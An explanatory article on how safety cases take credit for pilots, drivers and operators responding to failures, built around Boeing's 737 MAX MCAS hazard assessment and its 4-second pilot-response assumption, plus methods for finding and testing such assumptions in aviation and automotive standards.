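# Relying on pilots, drivers and operators to respond in time: human response as a hazard mitigation in safety arguments

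## How a human response comes to count as a safety measure

In safety engineering, a human response is an action a person takes that stops a failure from becoming an accident. The person may be a pilot, a driver, a plant operator or someone supervising an AI system. Designers of aircraft, cars, reactors and medical devices routinely rely on such responses. For example, a pilot can disconnect an autopilot that starts to push the nose down, and a plant operator can open a valve when pressure climbs in a vessel. Engineers who have to show that the whole system is safe may treat the response as one of its safety measures, alongside relief valves and backup computers. This is justified only if the person will notice the problem and act in time.

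### Hazard analysis and safety cases

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as an autopilot that can command a dive or an insulin pump that can deliver too much. Hazard analysis is the organised search for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how it fits into the engineering of a system such as flight control. Engineers first describe the environment (the aeroplane, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the people involved) and what the system is to do there. They look for circumstances in which the system and its environment could together cause harm, write safety requirements to address them, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard they have found. They often have to repeat these steps because a safeguard can introduce new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics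 bay, for example, they have to consider what happens when it fails. During this process they also decide how much of the protection will come from other equipment and how much from people.

The results feed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The paper's worked example is an insulin pump, and the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Most of the words in that claim need defining, including which pump it covers, what counts as routine, and what "adequately safe" means (here, that the risk from each hazard is as low as is reasonably practicable). The argument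 then splits by hazard into blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. Each branch splits further until it ends in evidence that a reader can inspect.

A safety case should cover operators' actions as well as equipment such as valves. Under *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, it should identify the procedures, training and operating limits that safety depends on, and explain how the operator will put them into practice.

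### Severity and probability

Engineers decide how much effort a hazard deserves by judging how bad the harm could be (severity) and how often it is likely to happen (probability). The worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be. Civil aviation uses a numerical scale, and the classes below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aeroplanes.

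| Class of failure | What it does to the flight crew | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on workload | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work, well within their capabilities | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly more work, or conditions that impair their efficiency | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Distress, or too much work for them to do their tasks accurately or completely | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
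| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, normally with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one occurrence in a billion hours of flying. Besides being that improbable, a catastrophic failure must not result from any single fault, so in practice the designer has to duplicate equipment or contain the fault. The middle column matters most here because severity depends partly on what the crew must do after a failure. An analyst therefore cannot assign a class without some view of how pilots will cope.

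The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, has a coarser grid, which gives a risk level for each combination of four severity categories and six probability levels. A hazard that could kill someone never falls below "medium", however improbable, unless the designers eliminate it. A hazard with negligible consequences is already "low" when it is likely to occur sometime in the life of an item. Arguing that a potentially fatal hazard is less severe can therefore reduce its risk level to "low", while making it less probable cannot.

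### Two ways of earning credit

Credit is the reduction in severity or probability that an argument claims for a measure. A human response can earn it either way.

A failure that would crash an aeroplane if nobody acted is classified as catastrophic. If the analyst adds that the crew will recognise and correct it, with a significant increase in workload, the failure is classified as major instead, although nothing about the machine has changed. Its allowed probability rises ten-thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The ban on single faults no longer applies, so the designers may use one sensor where they would have needed at least two. If the equipment closely resembles something already in service, a design review and a good service record are usually enough, and the detailed safety analysis, in which someone might have questioned the claim about the crew, is no longer compulsory.

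The FAA allows an analyst to lower a hazard's rating if the crew can recognise the failure and reduce its effects, but the crew's response may not replace proper system design. The analyst must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

The alternative is to leave the severity alone and claim that the harm will happen less often. Engineers usually show this in a tree. An event tree starts from a failure and branches forward at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the accident and runs back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In its simplest form, with the human response as the only safeguard, the calculation is the same in both:

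frequency of harm = frequency of the failure × probability that the response fails, given that failure

If the failure happens once in 10,000 hours and the operator misses or mishandles the response one time in 100, harm follows once in a million hours. If the operator actually fails one time in ten, harm comes ten times as often, and nothing else in the fault tree will reveal the mistaken estimate. The estimate must also be for the operator's performance given that failure, because an operator who is very reliable on an ordinary shift may be much less so when the fault behind the emergency has also corrupted the instruments. An argument may not count the same response twice, once to call a failure mild and again to call it rare.

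Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of human error. The *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff published in 2022, gives a method for doing so. The FAA, by contrast, does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. If the crew can recognise the indications and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may treat the corrective action as successfully done. In a fault tree, that amounts to a failure probability of zero, which is an odd result if the probability cannot be estimated. The protection comes from the conditions on this credit. The action may not require exceptional skill or strength or jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks, and the credit must agree with service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations.

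### The links of a response

In an invented example, a car has a lane-keeping system, which turns the steering wheel slightly to keep the car between the lane markings. A fault can make the system steer towards the next lane. The driver can still prevent a collision by correcting the steering within 4 seconds of the start of the fault.

"The driver will correct it" sounds like one event, but it is at least six.

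| Link | What has to happen | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The wheel moves, the car drifts, perhaps a chime sounds | The drift is gentle and the car's monitoring does not detect the fault |
| Noticing | The driver feels, sees or hears it | The driver is looking in a mirror |
| Diagnosis | The driver realises that the system is steering wrongly | The driver takes the pull for a crosswind |
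| Decision | The driver chooses to override the system | The driver waits for it to sort itself out |
| Action | The driver turns the wheel back by the right amount | The driver turns too little, or far too much |
| Effect on the system | The car obeys and returns to its lane | The steering motor resists, or the road is icy |

The safety argument can take credit for the response only if every step succeeds and all six together take no more than 4 seconds. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, given that the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole response would succeed only about 74% of the time.

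NRC staff divide the human response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action and coordination between teams. If any one of these fails, the response fails. Coordination does not apply to a lone driver, but it matters in a large plant, where the team that sees the reading may not be the team that can reach the valve.

An argument about people can easily overlook the parts that depend on the machine, which are the signal and the effect on the system. The FAA asks manufacturers to verify that the system gives the indication, with sensors and logic that detect the situation whatever its cause or the phase of flight. They must also verify that the crew will recognise the indication and can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time. A warning has to come while the aeroplane can still recover. Indicators can fail too, so the designer has to analyse the loss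 of a warning as a failure in its own right. If a failure without its warning would be catastrophic, the combination of the failure and the loss of its warning has to be extremely improbable.

### Where human responses rank among controls

Safety engineers rank controls in a settled order of preference, with human responses near the bottom. In the Department of Defense's version, the first choice is a design without the hazard. Failing that, the designer changes the design to make the harm milder or less likely, then adds engineered features that interrupt the accident sequence, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

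For the lane-keeping car, elimination would mean selling it without the steering function. A design change might limit the force of the steering motor so that any driver could overpower it. An engineered feature might be a second sensor, with the system shutting off when their readings differ. The chime ranks below these measures, and the paragraph in the owner's manual ranks last.

Chimes, warning lights and manuals reduce risk only if a person responds to them, so a safety argument that relies on them relies on a human response. The Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone where the harm could be catastrophic or critical, and an analyst cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of any amount of training or warning. The standard now covers hazards from autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, according to AcqNotes,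 a reference site on US defence procurement. Article 9 of the EU AI Act ranks safety measures in a similar order for high-risk AI systems.

A design can still rely on people. The FAA lists crew procedures among eleven techniques of fail-safe design, along with redundancy and isolation, but cautions that one technique alone is seldom adequate. Sometimes a person is also the only part of the system that can deal with a situation the designers did not foresee. Under the order of preference, though, anyone who settles for a warning chime should be able to show why the better controls were not feasible.

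### A credit and an unexamined assumption

Credit for a human response is legitimate when a reader can find and check it. For the lane-keeping car, the safety case would state which fault the driver is to correct, on what signal, by what action and within how many seconds. It would cite evidence, such as trials with ordinary drivers who did not know a fault was coming. It would also state which speeds and roads the claim covers, how many drivers are likely to fail, and what happens to them.

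Regulators ask for much the same. The FAA expects manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, and to include any crew action they rely on in the flight manual. If they cannot validate an analysis that depends on a critical assumption, they should add margin or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. The US Air Force tells its safety assessors to avoid assumptions when possible, and otherwise to make them conservative and justify them clearly.

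The defect can fit in a single row of a hazard log: "System steers towards adjacent lane. Driver corrects. Minor." After that, the team does no further work on the hazard. It can truthfully tell an auditor that it considered wrong steering, but it has not asked whether 4 seconds is enough time for the driver to correct it, because the rating that would have prompted the question already assumes that it is.

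It is hard for people inside a project to spot such a row. Hawkins puts confirmation bias first among the weaknesses of safety cases, because a team that starts from the belief that its system is safe looks for supporting evidence and tends to overlook the rest. Charles Haddon-Cave found a similar problem when he reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. The aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. He wrote that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

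Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the finished system met its safety requirements. They say the problem has been requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and they give the Boeing 737 MAX as their example.

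## What the Boeing 737 MAX assessment assumed about pilots

Boeing foresaw that an automatic function on the 737 MAX might push the nose down when it should not. It rated this hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that the pilots would notice and correct the problem in time. The FAA certified the airliner in March 2017 as a new version of a 1967 design. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, each after a wrong reading from one sensor made the function push the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

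### How MCAS worked

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, acted on the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail whose angle makes the aircraft tend nose-up or nose-down. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel. For quicker corrections they push or pull the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is set too far nose-down, the pilots have to pull hard on the column just to stay level.

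The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that they pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), described how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, then moved it back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

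The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can damage them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and could be switched off by pulling back on the column.

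At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a movement of 0.6 degrees took a little over 2 seconds and would end before most pilots could react. A movement of 2.5 degrees took about 9 seconds, so how far the stabiliser moved depended on how soon the pilots stopped it. The redesign therefore made the safety of the aircraft depend much more on how fast the crew responded.

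### Four assumptions and a rating

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of MCAS used these four assumptions, which it applies to the flight controls of all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise a control movement they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
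- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew follows the emergency procedures it has memorised in training.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would see the trim wheel turning, feel the column grow heavier or notice the change in flight path. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure well known to pilots, and follow the procedure for it. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches, and then trim by hand with a wheel. Boeing therefore judged that the worst result would be extra work for the crew and some loss of control capability, which fits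 the definition of a "major" hazard.

The assumption that pilots would re-trim immediately came almost word for word from a passage on control forces in the FAA's flight-test guide. The guide classes the force a pilot feels just after a failure as short-term because it assumes the pilot will soon trim it away. This convention is reasonable for deciding how heavy a control may be, but Boeing used it to predict what crews would do when MCAS failed.

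A stricter rating would have forced changes to the design. A system with one sensor can meet the limit for a major failure, but the limit for a hazardous one, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, is hard to meet when that sensor is exposed and the system has nothing to check it against. A catastrophic rating would have meant that no single fault could be allowed to cause the failure. Boeing would then have had to make MCAS compare the two sensors already on the aircraft, or limit its movements to what a pilot could always overcome.

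Boeing did rate the failure as hazardous in unusual manoeuvres outside the normal range of flight, which meant meeting a tighter probability limit. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, Boeing met that limit in a questionable way. It multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the probability of the aircraft being outside the normal range, so the system's own failure probability only had to be about 10⁻⁴. The factor of 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing flight-test cases, and the panel did not think it was meant for this purpose.

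### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its reasoning in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate, and for the length of time, that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose go down, and felt the forces on the column. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again and kept the rating.

These tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded whatever the cause. But on the MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading also starts the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also makes the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ, which sets off two more alerts. While the simulator pilots had only the stabiliser to deal with, a crew in the air would have to pick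 out its movement among several other problems, some with their own checklists.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found from internal emails that Boeing's engineers had come close to finding this gap. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked what would happen with a faulty angle-of-attack reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that this was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim.

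A meeting later that month did consider a sensor that falsely read high. The participants noted that the stick shaker and other systems would also react, that "MCAS is small in comparison", and that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS. They treated the other alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS, although those alarms would make its movements harder to notice.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it never worked through the simpler fault of one sensor reading high. Boeing also did not update its MCAS safety assessment after extending the function to low speeds, because it regarded high speed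 as the critical condition. It judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully re-trim the aircraft each time.

### What the crews did

MCAS acted on a false reading during three known flights. The first was the flight just before the Lion Air accident, on the same aircraft with a different crew. The table draws on flight-recorder data that the NTSB summarised from the preliminary accident reports.

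| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Alerts | Stick shaker, airspeed disagreement, altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a master caution |
| Length of first MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's response | Re-trimmed several times, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Re-trimmed after more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Re-trimmed twice, then used the cutout switches, but electric trim later came back on |
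| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. Using the trim switches would have stopped the first MCAS movement, but on all three flights it ran for 9 or 10 seconds, about as long as it could. So no crew, including the one that landed safely, trimmed against it within 4 seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move. The pilots may well have been pulling on the column in the meantime, but this did not stop MCAS.

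The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight noticed the automatic trimming only after it had moved the trim several times. The captain shut off the trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and shut it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with the stick shaker still going.

On flight 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, so the crew was also dealing with unreliable instruments. The pilots extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly re-trimmed, much as Boeing had assumed, but they did not recognise a runaway stabiliser or cut off the electric trim. The aircraft went into a dive when they did not fully undo the last few stabiliser movements.

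Boeing had also concluded that pilots could recover using the control column alone. Indonesian investigators later tested MCAS in a simulator. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they found that the column became too heavy to move after MCAS had moved the stabilizer twice unopposed.

On 7 November 2018, before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The revision instructed pilots to disconnect the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was out of trim, nose-down, and they could correct this only with the hand wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The pilots had to keep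 pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up movements by electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A crew that found the right switches could still be in serious trouble if it used them before re-trimming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA check whether the procedure put enough emphasis on re-trimming first. The panel also found that Boeing had expected MAX pilots to have flown the previous 737, while the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX.

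Before the first accident, few pilots knew that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA eventually agreed.

### Where the four seconds came from

The 4-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot checking how an aircraft handles a failure knows the failure is coming and could correct it at once. To make the test more realistic, the guidance adds a recognition time, often 1 second, and a reaction time of up to 3 seconds before the pilot makes the correction.

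The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction into a design assumption, namely that an airline pilot on an ordinary flight will respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction. For MCAS, the calculation was:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a stabiliser that was about 1 degree out of position. The calculation is correct, but the 1 degree figure depends entirely on the pilot responding within 4 seconds. If the pilots did not respond, the stabiliser moved the full 2.5 degrees. After a five-second pause, MCAS could move it again only if the crew had used the trim switches in the meantime, so even a partial correction allowed another MCAS movement.

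The panel found no studies to support the FAA's recognition and reaction times, and could not determine their basis. The 3-second reaction time dates back at least to 1968 guidance, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Under the guidance, some failures may take longer to recognise, but manufacturers can assume a recognition time of exactly 1 second without justifying it, because only shorter times require justification. The panel also cited experiments in which pilots took much longer than the times in the guidance.

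Boeing had some evidence of its own that 4 seconds might be too short. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found an email of 1 November 2012 about simulator trials of a runaway stabiliser in a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot keeps tightening. One test pilot, with help from the other crew member, recognised the problem and reacted in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the condition catastrophic because the aircraft could no longer be stopped from going too fast.

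The engineer who wrote the email asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing settled on "hazardous" for this manoeuvre, relying on training and teamwork. It repeated the 10-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about the finding. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he learned of it only while preparing for their interview in 2020.

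The committee often describes this as a test of an uncommanded MCAS activation, which the records do not fully support. The email's subject was the MCAS hazard assessment, but the trial was of a runaway stabiliser in a severe manoeuvre, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS more powerful. It also involved only one slow pilot. We cannot infer from it how long an airline crew would take shortly after take-off with the stick shaker going. It does show that the severity of the failure depended on how quickly the pilot acted, and that even a test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time. Boeing needed to know how common such delays would be among airline crews before relying on a typical time of 4 seconds.

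### How far Boeing's defence goes

The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no violations. Boeing says that its technical experts and pilots considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. One Lion Air crew managed it without having been told that MCAS existed.

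Boeing followed FAA guidance that allowed it to assume a quick response, but the FAA had no evidence to offer that pilots respond quickly. The NTSB pointed out that manufacturers may assume a correct response partly because they have to show that their controls and warnings minimise crew errors. Boeing could not show this for MCAS because it had not examined the alerts that would accompany a false sensor reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review added that Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilot action as the main protection before considering whether it could eliminate the hazard or add protective features.

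The flight that landed safely proves that a crew could stop MCAS. To justify the rating, almost every crew had to be able to do so. If crews succeeded 99% of the time, the chance of two or more failures in three independent flights would be

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. Three flights are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often crews would fail, but they are strong evidence against a success rate of 99%. Better training might have changed the result. Boeing, though, had claimed credit for the crews who would actually fly the aircraft, with the training and manuals they actually had.

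### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure could set off, and to improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. It wanted the same review for all other US-certified transport aeroplanes, and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together, and to require that these systems be installed.

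Boeing rewrote the MCAS software while the aircraft was out of service. The new version compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree significantly. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA approved the modifications and new pilot training in November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Several of these engineered safeguards resemble features of the tanker's MCAS. The pilots still matter, but they no longer have to stop a series of nose-down movements caused by one false sensor reading.

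Congress also required better cockpit alerts. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the agency's plan to equip the MAX family with an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts. New MAX aircraft must have both features starting one year after the 737-10 is certified, and existing aircraft must have them starting three years after. The 737-10 was still awaiting certification in December 2025.

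The law on response times is less settled. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added section 44743(b) to title 49. Under that section, *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking a new or amended certificate for an airliner with 30 or more seats must show that it has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. It must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and account for the scientific consensus among human factors experts. A figure of 4 seconds without such support would not meet this standard.

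However, the requirement takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under section 119(c)(6) of the same Act. An April 2026 copy of the U.S. Code still contains this condition and gives no calendar date. FAA (2021) summarised the provision as a ban on certificates for applicants who had not used realistic response times, without mentioning that the ban depended on later regulations.

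Undocumented assumptions remained a problem after the MAX returned to service. On 12 October 2022 the FAA wrote to Boeing about the 737-7, a smaller MAX awaiting certification. Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck* quoted the letter. FAA officials had reviewed several safety assessments of potentially catastrophic hazards and found that some depended on the crew to act, or assumed crew action in their calculations. Boeing had not documented all of these assumptions. The FAA told it to do so and to make sure it was not taking credit for crew action against catastrophic hazards.

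That restriction would not necessarily have caught the original mistake with MCAS. It covers only catastrophic hazards, and the assumed pilot response had already lowered the rating to "major". The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended a more direct check, in which the FAA would look at every major hazard that depends on crew action and ask whether it could be catastrophic.

A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) found that there was still no guidance on how to validate such assumptions in a hazard assessment (*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*, 2023). It recommended that industry develop a method that uses a representative group of pilots and covers response times and the combined effects of a failure on the cockpit. The FAA (2024) then amended the rules for system safety assessments, effective 26 September 2024, and in the same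 year issued its *System Design and Analysis* guidance, which includes the conditions on crediting crew action.

The FAA was revising its guidance on reaction times in a separate project. Broderick, in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, reported that the agency aimed to issue the revision by the end of 2025. Anyone preparing a safety case should confirm that the FAA has published the revised guidance before relying on it, and should separately check whether the regulations that activate section 44743(b) are in place. Either way, a manufacturer can meet the substance of that section by giving evidence for the response time it assumes.

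## Finding the human responses an argument depends on

Engineers can test an assumption about how a pilot or driver will respond only after someone has found it. Some of these assumptions are unwritten, as several of Boeing's were on the 737-7, and others are scattered across documents that different teams wrote for different purposes. A reviewer has to search the documents for the responses they mention, then rate the hazards again to find any responses that were left out.

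### Reading the documents

An assumed response can turn up in at least six places. The examples below are from the invented lane-keeping car.

| Where to look | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and risk ratings | A rating milder than the failure would deserve if everyone ignored it | "Minor", for a fault that steers into traffic |
| Fault trees and event trees | A human action, or a probability of human error | "Driver fails to correct: 0.01" |
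| Alarm lists | Every alarm, since an alarm prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it | A chime when the system loses the lane markings |
| Procedures | Steps that begin after a failure | "Switch the system off" |
| Training claims | Skills that the argument expects people to have | "Dealers demonstrate the system to buyers" |
| Instructions for use | Conditions that the user has to respect | "Keep both hands on the wheel" |

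*Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* (Hussey and Atchison, 2000) gives a method for preparing a safety case about an operator. The method starts with a description of the operator's tasks. This description must cover normal operation, maintenance and emergencies, and include the steps by which operators catch their own mistakes.

The reviewer then writes each response as one sentence that a test could prove false. The sentence gives who acts, on what signal, what they do, within what time and in what conditions. For the lane-keeping car it might read:

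> On a dry motorway at up to 110 km/h, an ordinary driver with both hands on the wheel feels it turn towards the next lane and steers the car back within 4 seconds of the fault starting.

The conditions matter as much as the time. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes track tests in which 61 people had to recover from false steering inputs at speeds of up to 110 km/h. Whether their hands were on the wheel significantly affected how well they recovered. If the car allows hands-free driving, the team needs another sentence, with its own evidence, for drivers whose hands are off the wheel.

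Boeing's assumption about MCAS would have looked less safe if it had been written as "An airline crew, with the stick shaker going and the airspeed displays disagreeing, notices the stabiliser moving and trims against it within 4 seconds." Boeing's simulator tests did not include the stick shaker or the disagreeing airspeed displays.

A procedure with two actions needs two sentences, because people can do one without the other or do them in the wrong order. The Ethiopian crew, for example, used the cutout switches before fully re-trimming the aircraft.

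Hussey and Atchison next work through the ways each action can go wrong. The operator may act too late, do too much or too little, act in the wrong direction, or do the right thing to the wrong object. For the lane-keeping car, the driver might swerve back too far and hit the barrier, a case that "driver corrects" does not cover. If the argument depends on the operator's skill or the state of the workplace, they also want evidence that these will hold for the whole life of the system.

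### The removal test

An analyst who reads the documents will find only the human responses that somebody wrote down. To find the rest, the analyst rates each hazard again as if nobody responded. If the rating gets worse, the original rating depended on a human response, whether or not the hazard log mentions one.

For a severity rating, the analyst assumes that nobody responds to the failure and rates the outcome. The rating for an MCAS failure then rises from "major" to "catastrophic". In a fault tree or event tree, the analyst sets the probability that the response fails to 1. If the argument assumed that the operator would miss one failure in 100, the calculated frequency of harm becomes 100 times as high.

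The analyst should remove all the human responses from the argument at once. If the argument credits both an operator and a supervisor, removing only the operator can leave the rating unchanged, even though the supervisor would have learned of the problem from the operator. The test should also include hazards that the team considered and dropped, since a common reason for dropping one is that "the operator would deal with that". Frequencies that differ by a factor of ten may fall in the same band on a coarse scale, so the analyst should also compare any available numbers.

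If the rating changes, the team has to give the reader a testable claim and evidence for it, but the design does not have to meet the harsher rating.

### Controllability in road vehicles

When an aviation analyst counts on the crew to respond to a hazard, the severity class changes, but a reader can't tell why from the class alone. Road-vehicle engineers record the expected response separately. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability is the ability of the driver, or of others at risk, to avoid harm by reacting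 in time. In a doctoral thesis on automated driving, Monkhouse traces the automotive use of controllability to DRIVE, a group of European research projects of the early 1990s.

| Class | Description | People able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

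Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the wording for C2, under which 90% or more of drivers or other road users are "usually able to avoid harm". The percentage is the share of people who usually succeed, not the probability of success in a single emergency, so an analyst should not enter it in a fault tree as that probability.

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is 6 or less, or any of the three numbers is zero, the hazard gets no level and ordinary quality management is enough.

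Suppose the lane-keeping fault occurs at motorway speed. The collision could kill (S3), and cars spend much of their time at such speeds (E4). The level then depends on the driver:

- no credit for the driver (C3): 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D
- simply controllable (C1): 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, level B

The team's claim that at least 99% of drivers can cope lowers the requirement by two levels. Showing that the dangerous situation had a low probability (E2) instead of a high one would have lowered it by the same amount. If 5% of drivers could not cope, the class would be C2 and the level would be C. To apply the removal test under this method, the analyst only has to replace the claimed class with C3 and add up again.

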